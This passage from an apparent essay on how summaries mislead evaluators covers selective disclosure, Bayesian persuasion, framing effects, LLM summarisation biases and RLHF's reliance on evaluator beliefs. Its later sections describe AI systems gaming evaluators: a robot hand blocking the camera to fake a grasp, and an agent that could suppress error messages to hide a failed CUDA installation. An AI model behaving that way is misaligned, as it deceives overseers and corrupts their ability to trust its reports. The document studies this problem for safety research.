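Milgrom also considered a version of the game in which the buyer can take in only $k$ of the $N$ observations. He showed that it has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the $k$ most favourable, and the buyer assumes that everything unreported is no better than the worst item in the report. The buyer isn't fooled on average, but still loses information. If a salesman with ten scores reports a 9, a 9 and an 8, the other seven could all be 8 or could all be 0, and the buyer has to judge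 both cases alike. In such an equilibrium, the salesman leaves out as many facts as the length limit requires and chooses the ones that help him least. A summariser that did the same with room for ten of the 1,000 well readings would report the ten cleanest, and would include the contaminated well only if it had room for all 1,000.

Sometimes a summary leaves something out because the summariser lacks the information. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, whose release would move the share price without changing future earnings. One answer, now standard in this literature, is that investors can't tell whether a silent manager is hiding something or has nothing to report.

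A small example shows how much this uncertainty can hide. Let a plan's quality be equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The summariser knows the quality with probability $p$. If it knows, it can prove the figure, but if it doesn't, it can't prove its ignorance. Let $t$ be the evaluator's estimate after silence. An informed summariser that wants a high estimate will conceal any quality below $t$, so silence comes from a mixture of ignorant summarisers, whose plans average 0.5, and informed ones with plans between 0 and $t$, which average $t/2$:

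$$t = \frac{(1-p)\cdot \tfrac{1}{2} + p\,t\cdot \tfrac{t}{2}}{(1-p) + p\,t} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad t = \frac{\sqrt{1-p}}{1+\sqrt{1-p}}$$

If the summariser knows the quality half the time, $t$ is about 0.41. The worst plan, with a quality of 0, gets an estimate of 0.41 if the summary leaves its quality out. The evaluator also marks down plans from summarisers that are truly ignorant, from 0.5 to 0.41. If the summariser knows the quality 90% of the time, $t$ drops to 0.24, and at 99% it is still 0.09. Disclosure becomes complete only as $p$ approaches 1. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* makes the same point about witnesses. A listener who is unsure of the facts is often also unsure how much the witness knows, and unravelling then fails.

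This uncertainty is hard to remove when the summariser is an AI. A fact may be missing from its world model, or present but inaccessible to whatever writes the reports. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, Qwen3-8B had evidently picked up information about a text's author that it couldn't give when asked. An AI may also have a legitimate reason for silence, such as protecting another patient's confidentiality. And an evaluator may not know which verdict an AI's training has inclined it towards, whereas everyone knows that a salesman wants to sell. An AI that has learned to be cautious, for example, may warrant suspicion when it says nothing about a plan's benefits.

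Even if all the other assumptions hold, people may not be sceptical enough. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a simple laboratory game between senders, who had private information, and receivers. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of what senders withheld, at least without repeated feedback.

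Suppose evaluators guess 2.5 on the scale from 1 to 5 when a summariser says nothing. Summarisers whose plans merit a 1 or a 2 then gain by staying silent, and evaluators overrate those plans by a full grade on average. Repeated feedback could correct this, but only if the evaluator later finds out what the summary omitted. The official would learn about the contaminated well only if people fell ill and somebody traced the cause.

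Hu, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* that truthful fragments of information can shift what language models believe. If a language model reads the summary in place of a human, checking that each fragment is true is not enough to protect it either.

### Choosing the test in advance

In the cases so far, a perfectly rational evaluator who knew what the summariser knew, and had time to read it, would have been safe. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) describes a case in which a summariser gains even though the evaluator knows exactly how it produces its reports and reasons correctly about them. The example uses a prosecutor and a judge, but it works equally well with plans.

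Thirty percent of plans are good. The evaluator considers approving a bad plan and rejecting a good one equally bad, so they approve any plan with at least a 50% chance of being good. The summariser wants every plan approved. The evaluator would reject every plan if they had no summaries, and would approve only the good 30% if they had complete and accurate ones.

The summariser can do better with a rule that always labels good plans "promising" and gives bad plans the same label 3 times in 7. Out of 100 plans:

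| | Labelled "promising" | Not labelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Bad plans | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

An evaluator who knows the rule can work out what the label means:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{promising}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7}} = 0.5$$

That is just enough, so the evaluator approves all 60 promising plans, even though they know that only 30 of the 100 are good. The judgement gap is 1 for the 30 bad plans they approve and 0 for the rest. If the summariser gave the label to more bad plans, the chance would fall below 50% and the evaluator would reject everything. If it gave the label to fewer, the evaluator would approve fewer plans.

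The evaluator gains nothing from this arrangement. They approve 30 good plans and reject 40 bad ones, so they decide correctly on 70 plans out of 100, but they would do equally well by rejecting every plan unread. A label of the same length that went only to the good plans would lead to the right decision every time, so lack of space is not the cause.

The summariser can call bad plans promising without cheating. In the original example, the law requires the prosecutor to report the full outcome of his investigation, but he chooses whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask the expert witness. A summariser could similarly pick a test that every good plan and 3 in 7 bad plans pass, then truthfully report which plans passed. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender can't distort or hide the result. Requiring the summariser to publish every test result would therefore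 do nothing here, and the evaluator would need a say in which tests to run.

If the evaluator reasons correctly, the only restriction on the summariser is that the evaluator's beliefs must average out to the starting belief. The rule leaves the evaluator at 50% for 60 plans and at 0% for the other 40, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow turn this into a general method. We plot the summariser's payoff against the evaluator's belief, which here gives a step, with a payoff of 0 for beliefs below 0.5 and 1 for beliefs of 0.5 or more. Then we draw the lowest concave curve that never goes below the plot. Here the curve rises in a straight line from 0 to the top of the step and is flat afterwards. Its height at the starting belief is the best average payoff that any reporting rule can achieve, which is 0.6 for a starting belief of 0.3.

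The summariser can exploit the step because a belief of 50% is as good for it as certainty, and a belief of 0% is no worse than the 30% the evaluator started with. If the evaluator gave a score in proportion to the chance that the plan is good, and the summariser cared about the average score, no rule would help the summariser, because the average would be 0.3 under all of them. So a summariser has less to gain from this strategy when an organisation acts on graded scores than when it asks for a yes or a no, although applying any cut-off to the scores later brings the step back.

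A stricter standard also helps. If the evaluator approved only plans with at least a 90% chance of being good, the summariser could win approval for at most a third of all plans. About 3 in every 100 plans would then be bad ones that were approved, and the evaluator would be right about 97% of the time. But the standard is hard to stick to. When a plan has a 60% chance of being good, approving it is the better choice by the evaluator's own values, and a summariser that expects the evaluator to give in will go back to the looser label.

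How well this fits an AI depends on when the choice is made. An AI that decides what to mention after it already has a detailed world model is in the position of Milgrom's salesman. Kamenica and Gentzkow's result applies to whoever sets the rule beforehand. That might be a developer who chooses which safety tests to run on a new system, knowing that regulators will see all the results.

### Clips of an agent's most important moments

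Selection can distort a verdict even if nobody is trying to influence it. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to help people judge an AI agent without having to watch everything it does. Their algorithm shows short clips of the moments that matter most by the agent's own estimates. For an agent in state $w$, let $Q(w,a)$ be its estimate of the total future reward if it takes action $a$. The importance of the state is the difference between the best action and the worst:

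$$I(w) = \max_a Q(w,a) \;-\; \min_a Q(w,a)$$

Amir and Amir tested this on Pac-Man, the game in which a character eats pellets in a maze and loses a life if a ghost catches it. Importance is low in an empty corridor, where the agent's direction makes little difference, and high when a ghost is one step away and a wrong turn would lose a life. People who saw the algorithm's clips assessed the agents' abilities more accurately than people who saw baseline summaries. One version of the algorithm avoids showing several clips of nearly identical moments.

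In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*, Huber and colleagues (2021) found the same advantage over randomly chosen moments. They also added saliency maps, which mark the parts of the screen the agent relies on, but in most cases these didn't significantly improve people's judgements.

The method can leave out harmful behavior when the agent's reward doesn't account for the harm, and these tests were not designed to reveal this. In Pac-Man, the agent learned to value points, which are also the measure of good play, so the moments it rates as important are the right ones to show. A delivery robot might instead learn from a reward for speed, with a large penalty for collisions. At a busy junction, its best action is worth 10 and its worst is worth −90, so the importance is 100. At a garden, driving across the flower beds is worth 10 and going round by the path is worth 9. The robot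 crushes the flowers every time, but the importance of that moment is 1. If the summary has room for five clips, all five will show the robot handling traffic well.

If the reward function gives no weight to flowers, crushing them changes neither the best value nor the worst, so the damage adds nothing to the state's importance under the formula. The damage can appear in the summary only by coincidence, such as when a flower bed is next to a busy junction. If the robot had given the flowers enough weight for the garden to rank highly, it would also have had a reason to take the path. The summary is therefore least likely to show the harms the agent is indifferent to, which are the ones the evaluator most needs to see. Wentworth's pictures of the world with the genocide have the same defect.

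Random clips are worse for judging skill but don't have this blind spot. If the robot spends 1% of its time in the garden, 50 random clips have about a 40% chance of showing the garden at least once. A summary that mixed both kinds of clips would give the evaluator some chance of seeing a harm nobody thought to put in the reward. We could also compute importance from the evaluator's values instead of the agent's, but that requires knowing those values in advance.

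### Omissions in medical summaries

Medicine is a good place to look for omissions, because specialists can often tell what a summary should have included. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (Lozano, Ihara and colleagues, 2026), ten specialists each answered one clinical question in 200 to 300 words. Three language models answered the same questions using a system that searched the medical literature. Each specialist then rated the answers to five questions they hadn't answered, without knowing who wrote them, for 200 ratings in all.

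To score completeness, raters started from 10 and took off a point for each missing concept, incomplete statement or missing key reference.

| Author of the summary | Average completeness score | Difference from the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Headache specialists | 8.86 | |
| Claude Sonnet | 8.40 | Not significant (p = 0.130) |
| GPT-4o | 8.26 | Significant (p = 0.025) |
| Llama 3.1 | 7.86 | Significant (p < 0.001) |

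The specialists' own summaries lost more than a point on average. These were experienced doctors with no reason to hide anything, so their score gives a rough idea of how much is lost when someone has to fit an answer into 300 words, or when two experts disagree about what belongs in it. Llama 3.1 lost about twice as much. But the AI system read only the papers' abstracts, so it couldn't have included a dosage that appeared only in the full text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models, and newer ones may well do better.

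These scores are not omission rates, which would require listing everything that should be in the summary and counting what was missing. Each flaw also lowers the score by one point, whether it is a missing reference or a missing warning about a dangerous drug.

Scores for summaries of patients' own records can also count the wrong omissions. Ahmad, Shyu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Generated Summaries for Cancer Patients*, studied an app made by their company, Careology, in which patients log their symptoms, medication, weight and mood. Claude Sonnet 3.7 summarises the entries for clinicians. A second language model graded 103 of these summaries on a scale from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.99 for factual accuracy and 0.86 for completeness, though the grader did not score every summary on both.

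When the researchers read the summaries with low completeness scores, they found that the main reason for the scores was that the patient's name didn't appear after the first sentence. The grader had penalised an omission that no clinician would care about. So although the scores fit the pattern we would expect from selective disclosure, with nearly everything true and a good deal left out, we can learn very little from the 0.86 about how often the summaries leave out something important.

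The human reviews are more informative. Nineteen participants compared summaries with the patient data behind them and rated most of them highly. Some complained about dosing errors and gave those summaries low marks for overall quality, but the medication information they expected had never reached the model. Others marked summaries down because the data seemed out of date, which the researchers traced to the summaries not stating the period they covered. The company was assessing its own product before launch, so the high ratings deserve some caution, but it had little reason to invent these complaints.

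The clinicians were in the same position as Dye's investors. A summary that doesn't mention a drug could mean that the patient isn't taking it, the model left it out as unimportant, or the model never received the medication list. Summaries got full marks when there was no data and the system reported that. A short line at the top giving the dates covered and the kinds of record the model received would let a clinician tell whether the patient takes no medication or the model was given no medication records.

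## Wording, order and emphasis

Two summaries can report the same facts and lead to opposite verdicts. In the standard demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for an unusual disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between two programmes described by the number of lives saved, and another group of 155 chose between the same programmes described by the number of deaths.

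| Description | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 do (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, the other 400 die, so the two sure options are identical to each other, as are the two gambles. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

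Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life or dollar matters less the further it is from that point. Suppose, for illustration, that value grows with the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people is worth √200, or about 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3, or about 8.2, so people choose the sure option. When the outcomes are counted as losses, 400 certain deaths are worth −20 and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths is worth about −16.3, so people choose the gamble. The full theory also gives losses more weight than equal gains and replaces probabilities with decision weights, but the preference in this example reverses even without those features.

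In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982), McNeil, Pauker, Sox and colleagues asked 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. All three groups found surgery substantially more attractive relative to radiation when the figures gave the probability of living instead of the probability of dying.

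More people also chose surgery when the researchers named the treatments, and when they gave life expectancy instead of the cumulative probabilities. Unlike the switch between the probability of living and the probability of dying, these two changes alter the information as well as the wording. The name of a treatment is an extra fact, and life expectancy is an average that doesn't show how many patients die early, much as the average well reading didn't show the contaminated well.

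### Replications

This result has held up well when other researchers repeated the experiment, unlike many famous results in psychology. In *Investigating variation in replicability*, Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014) retested 13 effects with 6,344 people in 36 samples, 11 of them outside the United States. They dropped the word "Asian" from the original description of the disease and named each participant's own country. The difference between the gain and loss versions was among the ten effects that replicated consistently.

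The size of the gain-loss framing effect also varied little between samples. Klein and colleagues found substantial variation mainly in the very largest effects. It made little systematic difference whether people took part online or in a laboratory, or in the United States or abroad.

Another of the 13 effects came from a 1941 survey about speeches against democracy. 62% said no when asked whether the United States should allow them, but only 46% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Klein and colleagues concluded that the original study had underestimated this effect.

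FORRT's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists four replications of Tversky and Kahneman's paper, all successful. One of them found the disease effect with both real and hypothetical diseases. The studies are mostly questionnaires about imagined choices, so they are better evidence that wording affects judgments than of how much it would affect an official with weeks to decide.

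### Reference points, order and detail

Gain or loss wording works by suggesting a reference point, but readers can also pick one on their own. Tversky and Kahneman describe someone who has lost $140 at the racetrack and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot at 15 to 1. The bet offers a gain of $140 or a loss of $10 if the bettor measures from the present, but a chance to break even or increase the loss to $150 if the bettor measures from the start of the day. Prospect theory predicts more gambling from people who measure from the start of the day, which fits the observation that bets on long shots are most popular in the last race. A summary of a factory's accident record could likewise compare this year with last year, with the industry average or with zero accidents, and all three comparisons could be accurate.

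The order of questions can also change people's answers. In a 1950 study, Americans were more willing to let communist reporters into the United States if they had first answered whether communist countries should let American reporters in. Klein and colleagues replicated this with North Korea as the other country. The questions were the same in either order, but answering the first reminded people of a principle that they then applied to the second. Similarly, opening a summary with a plan's benefits may affect how a reader interprets the drawbacks that come later.

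The level of detail can also change a verdict when the overall risk is the same. "One well in a thousand exceeds the limit" and "Two-year-old Ana drinks from well 614, which exceeds the limit" could describe the same water supply, and the second is likely to get a stronger response. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect. Ana's name and age are additional facts, so the two descriptions differ in more than wording, although anyone could have guessed that somebody drinks from the well.

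Tversky and Kahneman report an unpublished study of a hypothetical vaccine that cuts the probability of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People found the vaccine less attractive when it was described as effective in half of all cases than when it was said to give full protection against one of two equally likely virus strains with identical symptoms. The chance of falling ill was the same under both descriptions.

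### When the wording carries information

People who react differently to two wordings of the same fact may be making a reasonable inference rather than showing a bias, because a speaker's choice of words can reveal something. Someone who calls a glass half empty has probably seen it fuller, and a doctor who talks about the risk of dying may be giving a warning.

The wording of a summary can give readers evidence that its figures do not. Suppose half of all health programmes do better than expected. Officials describe 80% of these in terms of lives saved, but only 40% of the others. A reader who sees the "lives saved" wording should raise their estimate of the chance that the programme is one of the better ones from 50% to 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or about 67%.

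People do draw such inferences. In one of the studies that Klein and colleagues repeated, researchers asked people how much television they watched each day. Some participants saw a scale from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", while others saw one that started at "up to two and a half hours". Those given the lower scale were less likely to report watching more than two and a half hours. Participants apparently took the scale as a guide to what was normal, which would be sensible if the researchers had based it on ordinary viewing habits.

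The disease problem is also open to the objection. Its gambles state both possible outcomes, but its sure options mention only the people saved or only those who die. Some readers might take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200. The instructions called the estimates exact, which makes that reading less natural but doesn't rule it out. In the lung cancer study, respondents could work out the chance of dying by subtracting the chance of living from 100%, so they didn't need to guess at a missing outcome. They could still have taken the word "dying" as a warning. The objection may therefore explain part of these two results, but it's hard to say how much.

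It can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results. They asked 150 people to look at two decisions together and then make both:

- a sure gain of $240, or a 25% chance of gaining $1,000
- a sure loss of $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000

Most people (73%) chose both the sure gain and the risky loss. Together, those choices give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the risky gain and the sure loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750. This second combination is better whatever happens. When Tversky and Kahneman offered the combined versions to another group, all 86 people chose the better one. No hint in the wording could have made the worse combination a good choice. Participants showed a similar pattern when they played a modified version for real money.

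The objection doesn't undermine the result of a two-stage game either. In the first stage, players have a 75% chance of leaving with nothing. Before the game starts, they must choose whether the second stage, if they reach it, will give them a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45. In this version, 74% preferred the $30. The choice is equivalent to one between a 25% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $45, yet only 42% preferred the $30 when Tversky and Kahneman put it that way. One participant in ten played for real money. The two-stage version makes the $30 look certain, although the player probably won't receive it.

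When an AI writes the summary, its wording is informative only if that wording depends on the facts in a way the reader understands. A language model may have learned from people to use "lives saved" for better programmes. But if its training has led it to use that wording for every programme, the chance that this one is better than expected stays at 50%. A reader who infers 67%, as would be reasonable if a human official had written the summary, is mistaken.

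### More than one informed verdict

Framing shows that the informed verdict $V(w)$, against which the judgement gap is measured, may not be unique. Someone who knows that 200 of the 600 people will live and 400 will die knows everything relevant about the sure programme, but may approve it when thinking about the survivors and reject it when thinking about the dead. If we find $V(w)$ by asking people for their verdicts, we have at least two candidates, $V_{\text{gain}}(w)$ and $V_{\text{loss}}(w)$. An approval of the sure programme then has a gap of 0 measured against $V_{\text{gain}}$ and 1 measured against $V_{\text{loss}}$.

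If Tversky and Kahneman's two groups were alike, at most 22% of people would have chosen the sure option under both descriptions, and at most 28% would have chosen the gamble under both. So at least half would have changed their choice with the wording.

It isn't clear which frame is neutral, so a summariser can't solve this by choosing the neutral one. The programme saves 200 lives compared with doing nothing, but leaves 400 fewer people alive than before the outbreak. Both comparisons are true, and a reader could have good reasons for using either. The summariser could give both numbers ("200 people will live and 400 will die"), but the reader will probably still settle on one frame, and one number has to come first.

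Tversky and Kahneman compare a change of frame to a change of viewpoint in the mountains, where the nearer of two peaks can look taller. We can measure the peaks' heights without relying on how they look. Similarly, adding up the outcomes of the two money decisions shows that one combination is better, so a summary that adds them up is a better summary. The disease problem can't be settled this way. We can calculate that the two programmes save the same number of people on average, but not how much weight the evaluator should give to certainty.

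### Handling several frames

A summariser could show several frames together, giving both the lives saved and the deaths. The question about foreign reporters offers some support, because people who had considered one side of the comparison answered more consistently about the other. But showing frames together may not be enough. The people who chose the worse combination of bets had both decisions in front of them, and the instructions encouraged them to consider them together. Everyone chose the better combination only when somebody had added up the bets for them. Showing every frame also quickly becomes impractical, since a summary of ten sentences that can each be framed in two ways has 1,024 versions.

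A stricter approach is to keep only the verdicts that are stable across frames. An organisation could give each version of a summary to a different group of evaluators and act only if the majority verdict is the same in every group. The groups need to be separate because someone who has already read one version may repeat their earlier answer. The disease problem has no stable verdict by this test, since support for the sure option falls from 72% to 22% when the frame changes.

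The organisation would still have to decide what to do, and if it did nothing, 600 people would be expected to die. A verdict can also look stable because nobody tried the wording that would change it. In a plain choice between a sure $30 and an 80% chance of $45, 78% of people took the $30, close to the 74% who did so in the two-stage game. Anyone who tested only these versions would have missed the drop to 42% in the third version. If every version omits the same fact, agreement between them doesn't show that the verdict is right.

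The evaluator could instead set the frame, though the evidence that people do this well on their own is not encouraging. Racetrack bettors, for example, choose their own reference point when they measure gains and losses from the start of the day, and this makes them more willing to take bets they would normally turn down. A more promising approach is for the evaluator to fix the frame before seeing any results, for instance by requiring every report to compare each well with the legal limit. The summariser then can't pick whichever comparison makes the plan look best.

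A fixed frame can still distort the ranking of plans, since describing outcomes as gains favours safe plans over risky ones. So it works best for comparing plans with similar risks. For a decision that can't be undone, it seems worth also giving some evaluators the opposite wording. If their ranking is reversed, it seems worth discussing the reference point openly before anyone votes.

### Broader claims in science summaries

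Language models also change the wording of what they summarise when nobody has asked them to. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts, which were 200 abstracts from science and medical journals and 100 full medical articles. They looked for three ways in which a summary can make a conclusion broader:

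- It describes a whole category of people instead of the participants in the study.
- It changes the past tense to the present, so that "was safe" becomes "is safe".
- It turns a finding into a recommendation.

One original text, for example, reported that a weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. The summary generated by LLaMA 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. This summary omits the dose and the 26 weeks, and its wording also turns the result of one trial into a general statement about the drug.

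Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion of one of these kinds. The number of summaries that contained one was much higher for most of the newer models:

| Model | Simple request for a summary | Request that warned against inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more likely for every model that Peters and Chin-Yee tested this way except Claude. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may have made them more likely, as telling people not to think of something can bring it to mind, but they did not test this. The odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, was 0 instead of 0.7.

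For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also used summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times higher in the summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek than in the experts'.

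The study measures how far the wording moved but does not judge whether the broader claims were justified. Some changes look harmless, such as a summary reporting that caffeinated coffee "does not" significantly increase a type of irregular heartbeat, where the original used the past tense. The models also date from early 2025 or before, so the rates may be quite different for current ones. The more lasting lesson is probably that asking for accuracy failed, since that is the first thing most users would try.

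Readers may also disagree about what a broad claim means. "Statins reduce cardiovascular events" could refer to some patients, most patients or all of them. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2025) found that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret such statements differently. A scientist could therefore approve a summary as accurate while a patient draws a stronger conclusion from it.

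### Changed sentiment and emphasis

Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, measured how often models change the tone of a text when they summarise it. On average, the summaries changed the sentiment in 26.42% of cases and gave extra weight to earlier parts of the text in 10.12%. Product reviews often open with praise and end with complaints, so a summary that emphasises the beginning can change the overall impression without stating anything false.

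An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, shows which way the tone changed. Four models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews, and GPT-4o-mini labeled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. For the reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which occurred in 6 to 7% of summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth, Phi-3-mini. About 1 to 2% of the review summaries changed from negative to positive. For the interviews, most changes were between negative and neutral, in both directions.

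A neutral tone can itself be a distortion. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when people wrote essays on whether money buys happiness, heavy use of a language model raised the proportion taking a neutral position by 68.9% compared with a group that had no access to one. A language model classified the essays, so the figure depends on the threshold for neutrality, but an evaluator who read the essays would get the wrong idea of what the writers thought.

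Summaries can also introduce a slant. *Frame In, Frame Out* (2025) tests news summaries for interpretations that are absent from a human-written summary of the same article. Experts labeled some of the summaries, and models labeled thousands more. The paper finds raised levels of framing even in science and public health, where readers usually expect neutral reporting.

Alessa and colleagues tested whether such changes affect decisions by having 70 people read either original product reviews or AI summaries of them. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that people who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for the original reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, which makes summary readers about 60% more likely to say they would buy, not 32% as the university states.

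The result doesn't apply to ordinary summaries, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes in tone, such as from negative to positive. If 2% of summaries change that much and each raises purchases by 32 points, the average increase across all summaries is about 0.6 points, plus whatever the milder changes contribute. The experiment still shows that a changed tone can have a large effect on a reader who sees only the summary.

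There is also some evidence from real sales. *AI Summaries Overrepresent Fake Reviews*, a study of Amazon, found that sellers who manipulated their reviews received more positive AI summaries than other sellers, after accounting for average ratings. Their sales rank also improved significantly more than their competitors' after the summaries appeared. This is what we would expect if shoppers rely on the summaries, although the researchers had to estimate which products were likely to have fake reviews, and other differences between the sellers could have contributed to the result.

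Alessa and colleagues tried 18 ways to reduce these problems and found none that worked for every model and task. One method addresses the emphasis on the opening by summarizing the beginning, middle and end of a text separately, with about a third of the space for each. Another lowers the probability of words associated with negative sentiment. This may keep the summary of a neutral interview from sounding negative, but if one of 1,000 wells is poisoning people, the summary needs negative words to report it.

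## What happens when AI is trained on judgements of summaries

In June 2017, OpenAI and DeepMind's safety team released an algorithm that learns a task from human judgements instead of a written goal. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how it works. The AI system starts by acting at random. A person watches two short video clips of its behaviour and picks the better one. The algorithm finds the reward function (a rule that scores behaviour) that best explains the person's choices so far, and trains the system to score highly on it. The person is then shown new pairs of clips. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took a person less than an hour. The technical paper is *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017). Its lead author, Paul Christiano, later co-wrote "Eliciting latent knowledge".

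Another simulated robot was supposed to grasp objects. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping the object, and the evaluators approved. The summary they judged was a video clip, which showed depth poorly because the picture was flat. The researchers fixed this case by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distance easier to judge.

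Training reinforced whatever movements people approved of, so the robot could learn to hold its hand in front of an object without any concept of a camera or a person watching. Holding a hand there is probably easier than picking the object up. Developers now use the same general method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), to train language models.

### Why selection widens the gap

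Suppose one plan in a thousand is a fake that looks like a 10 but is worth 0. The evaluator scores every other plan correctly, and none of those is worth more than 9. For a plan picked at random, the average judgement gap is 0.01. But a system trained on the evaluator's verdicts looks for the plan with the highest score:

| Number of plans searched | Chance that the winner is a fake | Average judgement gap of the winner |
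|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1 |
| 100 | 10% | 1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 6.3 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 10 |

The evaluator is equally good in every row. An audit of randomly chosen plans would find that 99.9% of the evaluator's verdicts were right, and would give no warning of the result in the last row.

The damage depends on the kind of mistakes the evaluator makes. If the mistakes are modest and as likely to be too low as too high, searching for the plan with the best verdict still helps. For example, if true quality and the evaluator's error both follow a bell curve with the same spread, then on average half of the winner's lead in rating over a typical plan is error and half is real, so the winner is overrated but still good. The search does the most harm when a few bad plans look better to the evaluator than any good one.

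One part of this holds whatever the mistakes look like. Let $a_J$ be the plan with the highest verdict and $a_V$ the plan that is really best. Then

$$\text{gap}(a_J) - \text{gap}(a_V) = \big[J(a_J) - J(a_V)\big] + \big[V(a_V) - V(a_J)\big]$$

Neither bracket can be negative, because $a_J$ has the highest verdict and $a_V$ has the highest value. So whenever a search on verdicts picks a plan worse than the best one, the evaluator overrates it relative to the best plan. Unlike the prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's persuasion example, the system doesn't have to work out how the evaluator reasons, because it can find such a plan by trial and error.

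### Training on believed returns

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, develop this into a theory of RLHF. Let $w$ be everything that happened while an AI system carried out a task, and let $V(w)$ be its return, the total reward by the evaluator's own values. The evaluator sees only a summary $s$, such as a log file, and gives each possible history a probability $B(w \mid s)$. Their verdict is the return they expect:

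$$J(s) = \sum_w B(w \mid s)\,V(w)$$

When the evaluator compares two summaries, they choose $s$ over $s'$ with probability

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(J(s) - J(s'))}}$$

where $\beta$ measures how consistent they are. If both look equally good, they pick either half the time, and the greater the difference, the more reliably they pick the better-looking one.

Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator has seen everything, so it treats these choices as evidence about $V$. If each history always produces the same summary, unlimited comparisons determine $J$ up to a constant. Training then looks for the policy (the system's rule for choosing actions) with the highest average $J$, so it optimises for what the evaluator believes happened.

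Real people are less consistent than this formula, and Lang and colleagues call it an optimistic assumption. They also say the problem would disappear if the evaluator knew exactly which policy they were judging and reasoned perfectly. The evaluator's verdicts would then be right on average, even if they saw nothing. But training keeps changing the policy, so an evaluator who learned what a quiet log means from an early version of the system may misread the same log from a later one.

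Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error. A history's overestimation error is the amount by which $J$ exceeds $V$, or zero if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the amount by which $V$ exceeds $J$. They use these to define two ways in which training can go wrong, each relative to a reference policy, which is usually the best one:

- A policy shows deceptive inflation if it gets better verdicts than the reference policy and has a higher average overestimation error.
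- A policy shows overjustification if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is worth less.

Deceptive inflation requires no intention to deceive. Overjustification can do harm even though it leaves the evaluator better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a PhD student who meets an adviser for one hour a week. The student could report last week's work in 15 minutes and use the rest of the hour to discuss what to do next, but talks about last week for the whole hour. The adviser learns more about the student's work, but they never discuss the next steps.

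Lang and colleagues prove that if each history has a fixed summary, and no policy is best by both measures, then a policy with the highest average verdict must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. This follows from the equation for $a_J$ and $a_V$. The average gap equals the average overestimation error minus the average underestimation error. The trained policy has a larger gap than the best one, so it must have more overestimation, less underestimation or both.

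### Hiding a failed installation

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install the driver for an Nvidia graphics card and then CUDA, a package that lets other programs use the card. Installing the driver is worth 1. Installing CUDA adds 10, and a failed attempt subtracts 5. The agent can also add a short instruction that hides error messages. This has no effect on a successful installation, but a hidden failure subtracts 6, because the evaluator dislikes concealment.

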